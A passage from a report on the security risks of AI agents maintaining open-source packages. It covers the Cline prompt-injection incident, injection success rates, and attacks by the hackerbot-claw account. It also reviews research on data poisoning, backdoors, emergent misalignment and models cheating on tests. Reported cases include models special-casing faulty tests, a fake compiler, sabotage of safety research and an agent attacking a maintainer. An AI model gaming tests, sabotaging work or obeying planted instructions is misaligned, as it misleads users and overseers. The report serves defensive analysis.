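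Anthropic's experiments also suggest a partial remedy. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. An AI maintainer could have a second model examine each change without the discussion around it, as Holloran's agents already do. That model would not see the false endorsement or the denials, but it would also miss the public warning, so the maintainer would need a separate rule that any credible report of malware stops a merge until somebody has tested the code. People could abuse this rule to delay good changes, but for most packages a short delay does less harm than a malicious release.

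Testing suspicious code can itself be risky. In the British case, a member of the public opened some of the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the attacking agent briefly gained access to that environment. An AI maintainer could test every suspicious change this way, as long as its operator kept the publishing credentials outside the test environment.

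## Cline: a release hijacked through an AI that read bug reports

Cline is an open-source programming assistant that runs inside code editors and has a separate command-line version distributed through npm. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers began using an AI agent to sort the bug reports users filed on GitHub, so that people would get a first answer without taking up a maintainer's time. Eight weeks later, a stranger published a version of Cline on npm, using a credential that an attacker could have reached through the agent.

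### A bug sorter with a route to the publishing credentials

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had tools for running commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by filing a bug report. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger before the end of the month. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) explains that text in a report could get the agent to run an attacker's commands, which could then expose the credentials for publishing Cline. He tested the prompt injection only on his own copy of the repository, where the model followed the planted instructions every time.

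Cline had two safeguards that should have limited the damage but did little. The first was that the credentials within reach were for nightly test releases. But npm ties this kind of token to a package, and Cline used the same package for test and finished releases, so the token could publish to all users. The second was that finished releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule was part of Cline's own release process, and anyone with the token could bypass it by uploading directly to the registry.

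### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email to Cline's security contact. He wrote to a developer on January 8, messaged the chief executive on January 18 and emailed the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent the same day.

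The next day, Cline told Khan it had replaced the relevant credentials. An anonymous person then told Khan that they had obtained credentials for npm and a marketplace of editor extensions, and that these still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every old credential, and that an audit of all releases since December 21, including 41 on npm, had found nothing unauthorised. But somebody at Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one was still valid when an attacker used it on February 17. Cline later admitted to Khan that it "should have investigated that more carefully".

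Publishing the flaw gave other attackers a description to follow, but it probably did not cause the theft. Khan had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between January 31 and February 3, like those his own publicly available research tool leaves behind. If the break-in caused those failures, the attacker already had access while Khan's emails were going unanswered.

The bug-sorting agent had a real flaw and someone did misuse the token, but nobody has shown publicly that the thief got in through the agent. Khan calls the agent the most obvious path, and the inference is a good one, but The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* treats it as established.

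### What version 2.3.0 did

*Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), Cline's advisory in the GitHub Advisory Database, states that the attacker published version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. The only change was an added instruction that made npm install a second program, OpenClaw, along with Cline. The maintainers published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid at 11:30, when it had been available for just over eight hours. The attack did not affect Cline's version for code editors.

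*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. The Next Web equates this with roughly 4,000 developers' systems, which is probably too many, because automated builds also download packages and one machine can download the same one repeatedly.

OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent, and the advisory rates the incident's severity as low. Likhith, whose employer StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks, is more alarmed. He notes that OpenClaw can use the terminal and read the whole disk, and that it keeps running in the background even after the user removes Cline. He also cites a critical vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions from before late January, and the attacker's instruction fetched the latest one. The low rating fairly describes what this release did, but it barely reflects the danger, because the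 attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes, mainly because a user account, rather than Cline's usual automated workflow, had published it. A one-day cooldown on new releases would have protected everyone who used one, unlike in the event-stream and XZ Utils attacks. The rest of the delay came from Cline, where it was the middle of the night. An AI maintainer could have withdrawn the release within minutes of the alert.

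### How close this comes to a hijacked AI maintainer

The agent at Cline could not merge or publish, as a maintainer can, and an attacker needed several more steps to get from the agent to a token. It is still the nearest precedent for an AI maintainer, because it did the part of the job that requires reading what strangers write. Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern in AI code reviewers generally, where text that outsiders control goes into the model's prompt and the surrounding software acts on whatever the model outputs.

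A sole AI maintainer would read the same kind of text and would also have permission to publish releases. An attacker who steered it would not need to steal a token, because the agent could publish the release itself. StepSecurity's alarm might not go off, since the release would come from the usual workflow.

Human maintainers read strangers' messages too, but the attackers at event-stream and XZ Utils did useful work on those projects before compromising them. At Cline, one bug report could have been enough to compromise a release.

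However, the incident is stronger evidence about careless set-ups than about AI models. Cline let any stranger start a program that could run commands, even though the program only needed to read and answer bug reports. A more careful operator could have used the same model with much less risk, as long as its job was still only to read and answer reports.

### How often models follow planted instructions

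The security company Gray Swan tests models by hiding instructions in material they read while doing another task. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, and rival models did worse.

Newer models are much harder to fool. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026) gives results from a later version of Gray Swan's test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 had a success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. In the coding scenarios, the rate was 0.3% after 15 attempts. For the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was 9.2% after 15 attempts, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

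These attacks were fixed in advance, which makes the models look more resistant than they are. Claude Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% at release, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September results, the model's rate was 4.8%. Gray Swan's set had gained 670 new attacks by then, which probably explains much of the difference.

Anthropic also reports a harder test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. A second attacker was trained for longer and used more varied attacks. The extra safeguards in the table are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

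| Attacker against Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no extra safeguards | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original, with extra safeguards | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger, no extra safeguards | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger, with extra safeguards | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Without the detectors, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's system passes requests when a filter suspects that they concern hacking. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests in the test with the stronger attacker and never followed a planted instruction. That is very encouraging, although the filter may have passed on the most dangerous requests and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. The result is also of limited comfort to a project, because a maintainer handles security reports all the time, and an operator who pays for the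 newest model might often get the older one for that work.

Anthropic regards the harder test as deliberately generous to the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may expose them. Both points are less true in open source. Cline's instructions to its agent were public, and Khan could practise on a copy as often as he liked without Cline noticing. For an AI that maintains a public project, the realistic rate is therefore probably well above 0.1%, though few attackers could train a tool as Gray Swan did.

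Comparing suppliers is difficult. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score against known attacks and Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so an agent started today might do better or worse than these figures.

Even a small success rate adds up when a project receives many malicious reports. Suppose tidydate receives 5,000 bug reports and pull requests a year, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. If each of those 100 has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Among a thousand packages like it, attackers would hijack about 95 a year. At the original attacker's 2.05% success rate with the safeguards on, tidydate's yearly chance of being hijacked would be 87%.

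The calculation wrongly assumes that the attempts are independent. For Opus 4.5, the same formula predicts a 99% chance of success after 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%, presumably because a model that resists an attack once tends to resist similar ones. The true figures for tidydate may therefore be lower. They could also be higher, because an attacker who finds a text that works will keep using it.

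### Two projects where the AI refused

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the automation of well-known projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline had used. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) counts 16 pull requests, two bug reports and eight comments in nine repositories between February 27 and March 2. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) dates the account's first activity to February 21.

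On February 28 the account opened a pull request on the ambient-code/platform project, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed incoming changes. The pull request replaced the rule file that Claude read before reviewing with one containing instructions to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude did neither, and began its review with a security warning. The account tried again with the instructions disguised as ordinary review guidelines. In a review that took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents, Claude advised the maintainers not to merge.

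Sharma points out that the limits on the reviewer's tools were a second safeguard, in addition to the model itself. The reviewer could read changes and post comments but not write files, so it could not have altered the front page even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted the false approval, which would matter in a project where another program merges any approved change.

Datadog, which makes monitoring software, is an even closer comparison with Cline because it also had an agent based on Claude sorting incoming bug reports. On February 27, hackerbot-claw sent it two reports containing instructions for the agent. The agent recognised both as attempts to manipulate it and sorted the reports as usual. Hamsen and his colleagues at Datadog noticed that the attacker had known about some of the agent's defensive instructions and tried to cancel them. The agent had no access to important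 credentials in any case.

The four refusals are encouraging, but the attacks were not subtle. The texts sent to Datadog named the attacker and told the agent to ignore its instructions. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test, which also planted instructions for other AIs, made more effort to blend in. The Next Web concludes that models' defences are inconsistent, since the same sort of attack works in one place and fails in another. Differences in the models, texts and permissions could explain much of that inconsistency.

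Most of hackerbot-claw's successes came from exploiting ordinary mistakes in the scripts that test and label incoming changes, rather than from persuasion. It ran its own code at several projects (Sharma gives the number as four in one place and six in another). At the worst affected, the widely used security scanner Trivy, the attacker stole an access token, took over the repository and deleted years of releases. An AI maintainer that never followed a planted instruction could still lose its project this way if the project's scripts were not secure.

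### Keeping the reading away from the publishing

Cline first removed the agent. It also cut a connection between its publishing workflow and its other automated jobs, and promised stricter limits on any future agent. Khan had advised limiting such an agent to reading files and a few necessary actions on GitHub.

Hamsen and colleagues show how far this separation can go. In their example, a model reads the title of a pull request and writes one word: new-feature, bug-fix or documentation. The model can read one file and write to another, but it has no credential for changing anything on GitHub. A separate step, which has the credential but contains no AI, checks that the word is one of the three and attaches the label, so the worst a stranger's title can cause is a wrong label.

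Short-lived credentials can replace permanent tokens like the one Cline failed to revoke. According to the advisory, Cline now publishes through a workflow that npm recognises, so it does not need to store a permanent token. Likhith says all of Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used this method. If he is right, the old token had stayed valid alongside the new method, which gave little protection until somebody deleted the right token. Even with short-lived credentials, an attacker who controls the workflow can publish through it while the credential lasts.

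The last defence is human approval. Datadog requires it before a change enters the main code and does not let its automation approve pull requests. When hackerbot-claw ran code in another of Datadog's repositories, it could add a harmless side branch but could not change the main code or the version tags. Approval works best where an attacker can't bypass it. Cline put the approval step inside its own process, whereas npm's staged publishing, introduced three months later, puts it at the registry.

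### What a sole AI maintainer would have to do without

Some safeguards don't require a person to review each release. An operator could give a sole AI maintainer short-lived credentials and restricted tools. The operator could also publish test releases under a separate package name with separate credentials, as Khan recommends, so that someone who stole a test credential could reach only people who had chosen to try unfinished versions.

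By definition, a sole AI maintainer would publish releases without human approval, and it could only partly separate reading from publishing. The operator might use one agent to read reports and another to merge and publish. But the publishing agent needs more information about what is wrong with the package than a choice of three words can convey. If it receives a summary or a proposed fix, an attacker who has steered the reading agent can influence its contents. The publishing agent could rely on the code and test results alone, which would remove most of the persuasive text, but strangers also write code and can put such text in the comments.

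The operator also has to decide who receives warnings. An AI maintainer would probably have done better than the people at Cline in two ways. It would have read Khan's first email on January 1, and it could have tried the old token after trying to revoke it and found that it still worked. But if an attacker has hijacked the agent, warnings about the hijacking go to the agent itself. Khan at least had a developer and a chief executive to try next. Users of an AI-maintained package would need the address of a person who can revoke its credentials without going through the agent.

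## Experiments on poisoned and misaligned models

The safeguards that Cline lacked limit what an agent reads and what it can do afterwards. They help less if the fault is in the model itself, because its judgement is then bad before it reads anything. The operator of tidydate could open the rule file and delete the line about time-zone tables, but nobody can work out a model's training by inspecting the finished model, and operators seldom see the data their supplier used. Most knowledge of corrupted models comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt a model on purpose and measure how its behaviour changes.

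### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

This line of research began in 2025 with *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further, on a smaller set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes. The models learned to write such code, but they also began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans, and some gave malicious advice. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

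Insecure code alone did not cause the change, since models stayed well behaved when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned models had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as a style of programming. *Emergent Misalignment* describes a further experiment in which models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an operator who tested one without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

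The size of the effect is in dispute. A commenter on the forum post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that another Qwen model gave misaligned answers only 4% to 5% of the time, and that a replication reached 6%. The commenter also objects, fairly, that the most dramatic figures depend on hand-picked questions or on prompts that resemble the training examples. A maintainer that made one bad decision in twenty would still be unusable, but nobody has shown that misaligned answers to general questions predict bad merges.

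*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) helps explain why the misbehaviour spreads. A model can learn only the narrow misbehaviour if training also penalises it for departing from its original answers elsewhere. Without that penalty, training favours general misalignment, which fits the examples better and is harder to disturb.

A later result from Anthropic is closer to a maintainer's work because the model learned its bad behavior from coding exercises. In reward hacking, a model earns its reward in training without doing the intended task, for example by making the tests pass with a trick. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* (2025) reports that reward hacking in production training can make a model broadly misaligned, to the point of attempting sabotage. Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans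 on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that Anthropic let such a model help with safety research in a real codebase, and the model tried to sabotage the work.

### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They then checked whether each model had acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on.

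The number of malicious documents needed was nearly the same at every size, about 250 according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest, so the share that an attacker would have to control shrank accordingly. Souly's team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) also reports it in a safety classifier, though the backdoor tended to make the classifier less robust, which might expose the backdoor.

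One person can easily publish 250 documents, and models learn from public text and code. But making a commercial agent approve a particular contributor's changes would be much harder than putting a backdoor in a research model. Some stages of training are also harder to poison. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Rando and Tramèr on preference data, the ratings used to train a model to give answers people like. Poisoning less than about 5% of those ratings failed to produce a backdoor that worked for every kind of request.

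A developer might at least hope that plenty of clean data would dilute the poison. Clarke and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. They fine-tuned two small open models and a simple image classifier on poisoned examples alone, then on the same kind of examples mixed with clean ones. They measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present:

| Behaviour | Model | Poisoned data only | Clean data added |
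|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Adopts a 19th-century persona | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives misaligned answers | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads marked digits | Image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Misaligned answers are the most worrying behaviour in the table but show the smallest increase. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and the researchers took the figure for each run from its worst point. The rate stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary instruction without the trigger, so a test that never used the trigger would have missed the change.

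The researchers suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. Suppose a new employee has seen only changes from the Lisbon office, all of which went through without review. The employee would naturally conclude that this kind of change needs no review. After seeing other offices' changes go through review, the employee would conclude that Lisbon is special and might start treating its other requests differently too. The researchers' simple statistical model reproduces the general shape of their results, but it doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data.

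The language models in these experiments had only about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the team constructed the poisoned data itself. In other studies, clean data made no difference or weakened the poison. In one of them, the effect nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a clean source. Adding clean data to poisoned data is therefore not generally dangerous, but testing a suspicious batch separately can't prove it harmless. An operator who fine-tunes an agent on a project's history is training it on text and code that strangers wrote, and should test the finished model as well as the data.

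### Data that passes inspection

AI developers screen training data for worrying content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, asked whether an AI could find data that passes such a screen and still misaligns a model. They told a Claude model to write training data for a small research model and let Claude practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After enough attempts, Claude wrote data that passed the monitor and misaligned the research model.

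The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by providing the monitor to practise on, which outside attackers would rarely have. Screening is also only one of several defences, and nobody deployed the resulting models. Even so, the result shows that a clean screening report is weak evidence of safety when the data's author has had many tries at passing the screen.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without an AI adversary. Its researchers taught models false facts using two sets of training data. The set that described a world in which the false fact was true misaligned the models less than the other, though the researchers could see no difference in harmful content between them. A method for finding character traits in a model's internal activity could detect the falsehoods, but not how much misalignment they would cause.

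Unwanted traits can also get past data filters when nobody has poisoned the data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied Google's Gemini after fine-tuning on example answers written by another model. Gemini had picked up traits including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Deleting small sets of examples removed neither trait, but having a different model answer the same questions removed both. The researchers do not yet know exactly which features of the data carry such traits past a filter. If a supplier trains its next model on answers from the last one, a flaw in a maintenance agent could pass to its successor.

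### Passing the test instead of doing the job

Quiet misalignment, which involves no attacker, is easiest to see in tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude models programming problems whose tests no correct program can pass, so any model that passed had cheated.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 problems with faulty tests, Opus 5.5 passed five of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed two of 120. All of Sonnet's passes came from the 90 problems in which a single test expected a wrong value, so it cheated on 43% of those. No model passed a problem whose tests contradicted each other. The models cheated by adding a special case to the program to satisfy the faulty test, and they did not change the tests themselves. In 16 of the study's 55 cheats, the model wrote the special case into its first draft, before running any tests.

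Suppose one of tidydate's tests wrongly expects February 2100 to have 29 days, although 2100 is not a leap year. An honest agent would report the faulty test. An agent that behaved as Sonnet often did would add a day to that month alone, and every test would pass. A pension company that used tidydate to schedule payments could then schedule one for February 29, 2100, a date that doesn't exist.

Ghosh also found a cheap remedy. On 60 of the problems with one wrong test, Sonnet cheated 22 times. Adding one sentence to its instructions changed this considerably:

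| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 problems |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

Sonnet still solved the ordinary problems as well as before. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models admitted the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of 52 cheats. An operator should therefore ask for such a report with every release and make sure somebody reads it. The results come from short puzzles and one supplier's models, so the rates may be quite different for other agents and longer work.

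Larger jobs seem more prone to this kind of failure. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that combined the features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

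The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The agent wrote a fake one that stored the right answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The system that chose between versions used only the visible test scores, so it kept the fake one.

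Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *SpecBench* calls all of these gaps between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too harsh for what may just be unfinished engineering, though users would get broken software either way. The tasks involved building programs from scratch, whereas a maintainer usually changes code that already works. The agents also used models from before the summer of 2026.

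In package maintenance, the same tendency could show up in small changes that look reasonable. An agent trying to finish a release might loosen a test so that it compares the date but no longer the time, or disable a test on Windows, which is sometimes the right thing to do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts by software-repair agents, warns that changes to the testing setup can alter which tests run, and that reviewers must distinguish them from legitimate compatibility fixes. An agent judged by its rate of closing bug reports might ask each user for more details and close the report after three days of silence, and the users who gave up would often be those with the hardest bugs.

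Adding more tests only partly solves the problem. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 points to nine for one database but grew by 25 points for the compiler. Tests that the agent does not control would be a better check. Downstream projects already have many, and the volunteer who offered to take over R's XML package had prepared a machine for testing the packages that depended on it. An agent that must pass those tests before every release might eventually tailor its code to them too, so some should stay private.

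### One model behind a thousand packages

A fault in a shared model, like a rise in its price, can affect every package that depends on it.

Suppose 1,000 packages each have a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year. The expected number of compromised packages is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whatever the causes. How the failures cluster depends on how much of the risk the packages share. In the middle column of this table, a tenth of each package's risk comes from the shared model and the rest is its own:

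| In one year | All risks independent | One-tenth shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected compromises | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 59% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even the small shared part makes a year with ten or more compromises about 900 times as likely. Past experience would also be a poor guide, because with one shared cause, 999 years in 1,000 would pass without incident and people would reasonably conclude that the arrangement was safe.

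An individual user may still be better off with the shared model. If each package has a 0.1% yearly chance of being compromised and the risks are independent, a program that includes 50 of these packages has a 4.9% yearly chance of containing at least one compromised package (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). If the risk is entirely shared, the chance is 0.1%. That is a large improvement for a company that would lose its passwords to a single bad package. The harm is collective, because in a year when the packages were compromised, there would be few unaffected ones to switch to and too few people to repair the rest.

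The calculation exaggerates the worst case, because a thousand packages would not all publish on the same day, and the first discoveries would give other operators time to switch their agents off. Using several suppliers would also help. If four independent models each maintained 250 packages, the yearly chance of losing at least one block of 250 would be about 0.4%, but the chance of losing all 1,000 would be one in a trillion. Real suppliers' models are less independent than this because they train on much of the same public text, and the same few hundred poisoned documents could end up in several of them.

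### From research models to deployed ones

Most of the poisoned models were far smaller than those that now maintain packages. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to poisoned data. If that trend continues, experiments on small models understate the danger. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models do less gaming. Stronger models had smaller gaps in Zhao's tests, which is a reason not to economise on a maintainer's model, but Ghosh found that Sonnet cheated more than both the weaker Haiku and the stronger Opus.

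Some of the evidence, including the misaligned GPT-4o and the traits that survived filtering in Gemini, comes directly from commercial models. Anthropic (2026) found misaligned behaviour by agents in simulations with frontier models from several developers. Because the company was looking for such behaviour, its results show what the models can do but not how often they would do it in ordinary work. Anthropic also describes a real case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python package for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's pull request. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

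The backdoor results are harder to apply to commercial models. None of these experiments put a poisoned model through everything a commercial supplier does before a release, such as further training and several rounds of testing, and a backdoor that survives in a laboratory might not survive that process. The gaming results require much less extrapolation because Ghosh used current models with their standard settings.

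### What tests and bug reports would catch

A supplier would have a good chance of noticing a model that had become openly malicious. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried Anthropic's pre-release checks on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three of these models and flagged neither of two harmless ones. *Knowingly Wrong* likewise concludes that standard benchmarks could detect the broad misalignment its false facts produced. A model like Betley's would probably never become the maintainer of tidydate.

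However, the three saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which production auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them. In Rosu and Wang's own first attempts to train an auditor, it learned to produce alarming findings instead of accurate ones, which is a familiar failure. They then trained a small model to audit about as well as a much stronger one, so these checks are getting better.

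Misalignment that depends on a trigger is even harder to find. Clarke and colleagues describe research in which the usual remedies removed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

After release, users would find many of the remaining faults. Quiet misalignment tends to produce ordinary bugs, such as wrong dates, and open-source projects have plenty of people who report those. Volunteers at CPAN Testers found failures that koan and its reviewer had missed, and Fedora's developers removed the useless Anaconda patch from the source code two days after its release. For a package with many active users, bug reports may well be the best protection, provided the agent cannot close them unread.

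Bug reports help much less against deliberate sabotage. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 11 sabotaged research codebases, in which the best AI auditor scored 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People with AI assistance did slightly worse. A backdoor in a maintainer's model would also cause no bugs until somebody used the trigger. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed his logins by half a second, but a model that approved a malicious change would not slow anything down.

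## npm after the Shai-Hulud worm: what signing can and cannot show

Tests and bug reports would probably miss well-hidden sabotage, so downstream users might rely on the registry and its signatures instead. npm has strengthened both since September 2025, when a worm (malware that spreads by itself) began publishing infected versions of ordinary packages. The changes make it much harder for an outsider to publish under a maintainer's name, but they do little to stop a maintainer from publishing something harmful.

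### A worm that published from its victims' accounts

Early that month, somebody posing as npm support tricked the developer Josh Junon and put malware into 18 of his packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* puts their combined downloads at over 2.5 billion a week. The Shai-Hulud worm followed about a week later. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for publishing tokens, then used the tokens to infect the packages they maintained.

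GitHub learned of the worm on September 14 and removed more than 500 compromised packages, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The count in Briefly is 195 packages with over 500 malicious versions between them, so GitHub's figure may refer to versions.

GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes a second wave in November that stole a wider range of secrets, targeted build systems and could destroy data. The worm also raised the packages' version numbers slightly, so the infected versions looked like routine updates. Removing them did not end the danger, because an attacker can keep some of the stolen tokens and use them weeks or months later.

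The Mini Shai-Hulud wave of May 11, 2026, began at TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages for building websites. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The worm then reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. TanStack's team had no alert for its own releases and heard about the attack from outsiders, according to the website devtake. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The security firm Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code the company delivers to users, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

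Registries usually remove such releases quickly. In the twelve stolen-credential attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for two and a half days at most.

A worm like this could infect an AI maintainer's environment as easily as a human maintainer's, because the AI also has to install other people's packages to test its own. Even a security tool in the build can leak credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report: LiteLLM/Telnyx supply-chain attacks* (2026) describes how a compromised copy of the scanner Trivy exposed a publishing token, after which malicious versions of two popular packages appeared. This is another reason to keep publishing credentials out of the environment where an agent runs its tests.

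### The axios takeover

The attack on axios on March 31, 2026, started with a fake business contact. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes lead maintainer Jason Saayman's later account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, plausible posts and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. In a video meeting that followed, apparently with several people, he was told that something on his computer was out of date. The supposed update he installed gave the attacker control of the computer and access to his npm account. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the operation to a North Korean group.

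The first malicious version of axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, came out at 00:21 UTC. By about 01:00, outsiders were reporting it on the project's page, and the attacker was using Saayman's account to delete their reports. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, could not lock the attacker out because Saayman's account had greater permissions (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*). DigitalBrainJS told the community about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both malicious versions at 03:15, almost three hours after the first came out.

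Saayman had turned on two-factor authentication. The current version of axios also used trusted publishing, in which the build system proves its identity to the registry for each release, so it needs no stored token. But npm still accepted releases published directly from Saayman's account, which let the attacker bypass trusted publishing.

An agent would not join a video call with a stranger, but its operator might, and the operator's account has more permissions than the agent's. Axios also had a second person who saw what was happening and knew whom to contact. An agent might notice an unfamiliar release sooner, but an attacker with the operator's account could switch the agent off first.

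### What the registries changed

After the first wave, GitHub announced that npm would accept releases in only three ways: by hand with a second login factor, with a token that expires within seven days, or through trusted publishing. Much of this has happened, though some of it more loosely than planned. These are the main changes and their status in early December 2026:

| Date | Change | Status |
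|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Trusted publishing on npm | Optional |
| After September 2025 | End of npm's long-lived "classic" tokens | In force |
| February 2026 | Cooldown setting in npm's installer | Off by default |
| May 2026 | Staged publishing, with human approval | Optional |
| June 2026 | 72-hour freeze on important npm accounts after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | In force |
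| June 2026 | Limits on what outsiders' changes can alter in GitHub's build system | In force |
| July 2026 | No installation scripts by default | In force |
| July 2026 | Three-day wait in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates | On by default |
| January 2027 | No direct publishing with tokens that skip the second factor | Planned |

npm seems not to have kept to the seven-day limit on tokens. *NPM registry sets stage for more secure package publishing* describes developers who resent renewing their tokens "every 90 days or less". It also notes that trusted publishing still doesn't work for a package's first release.

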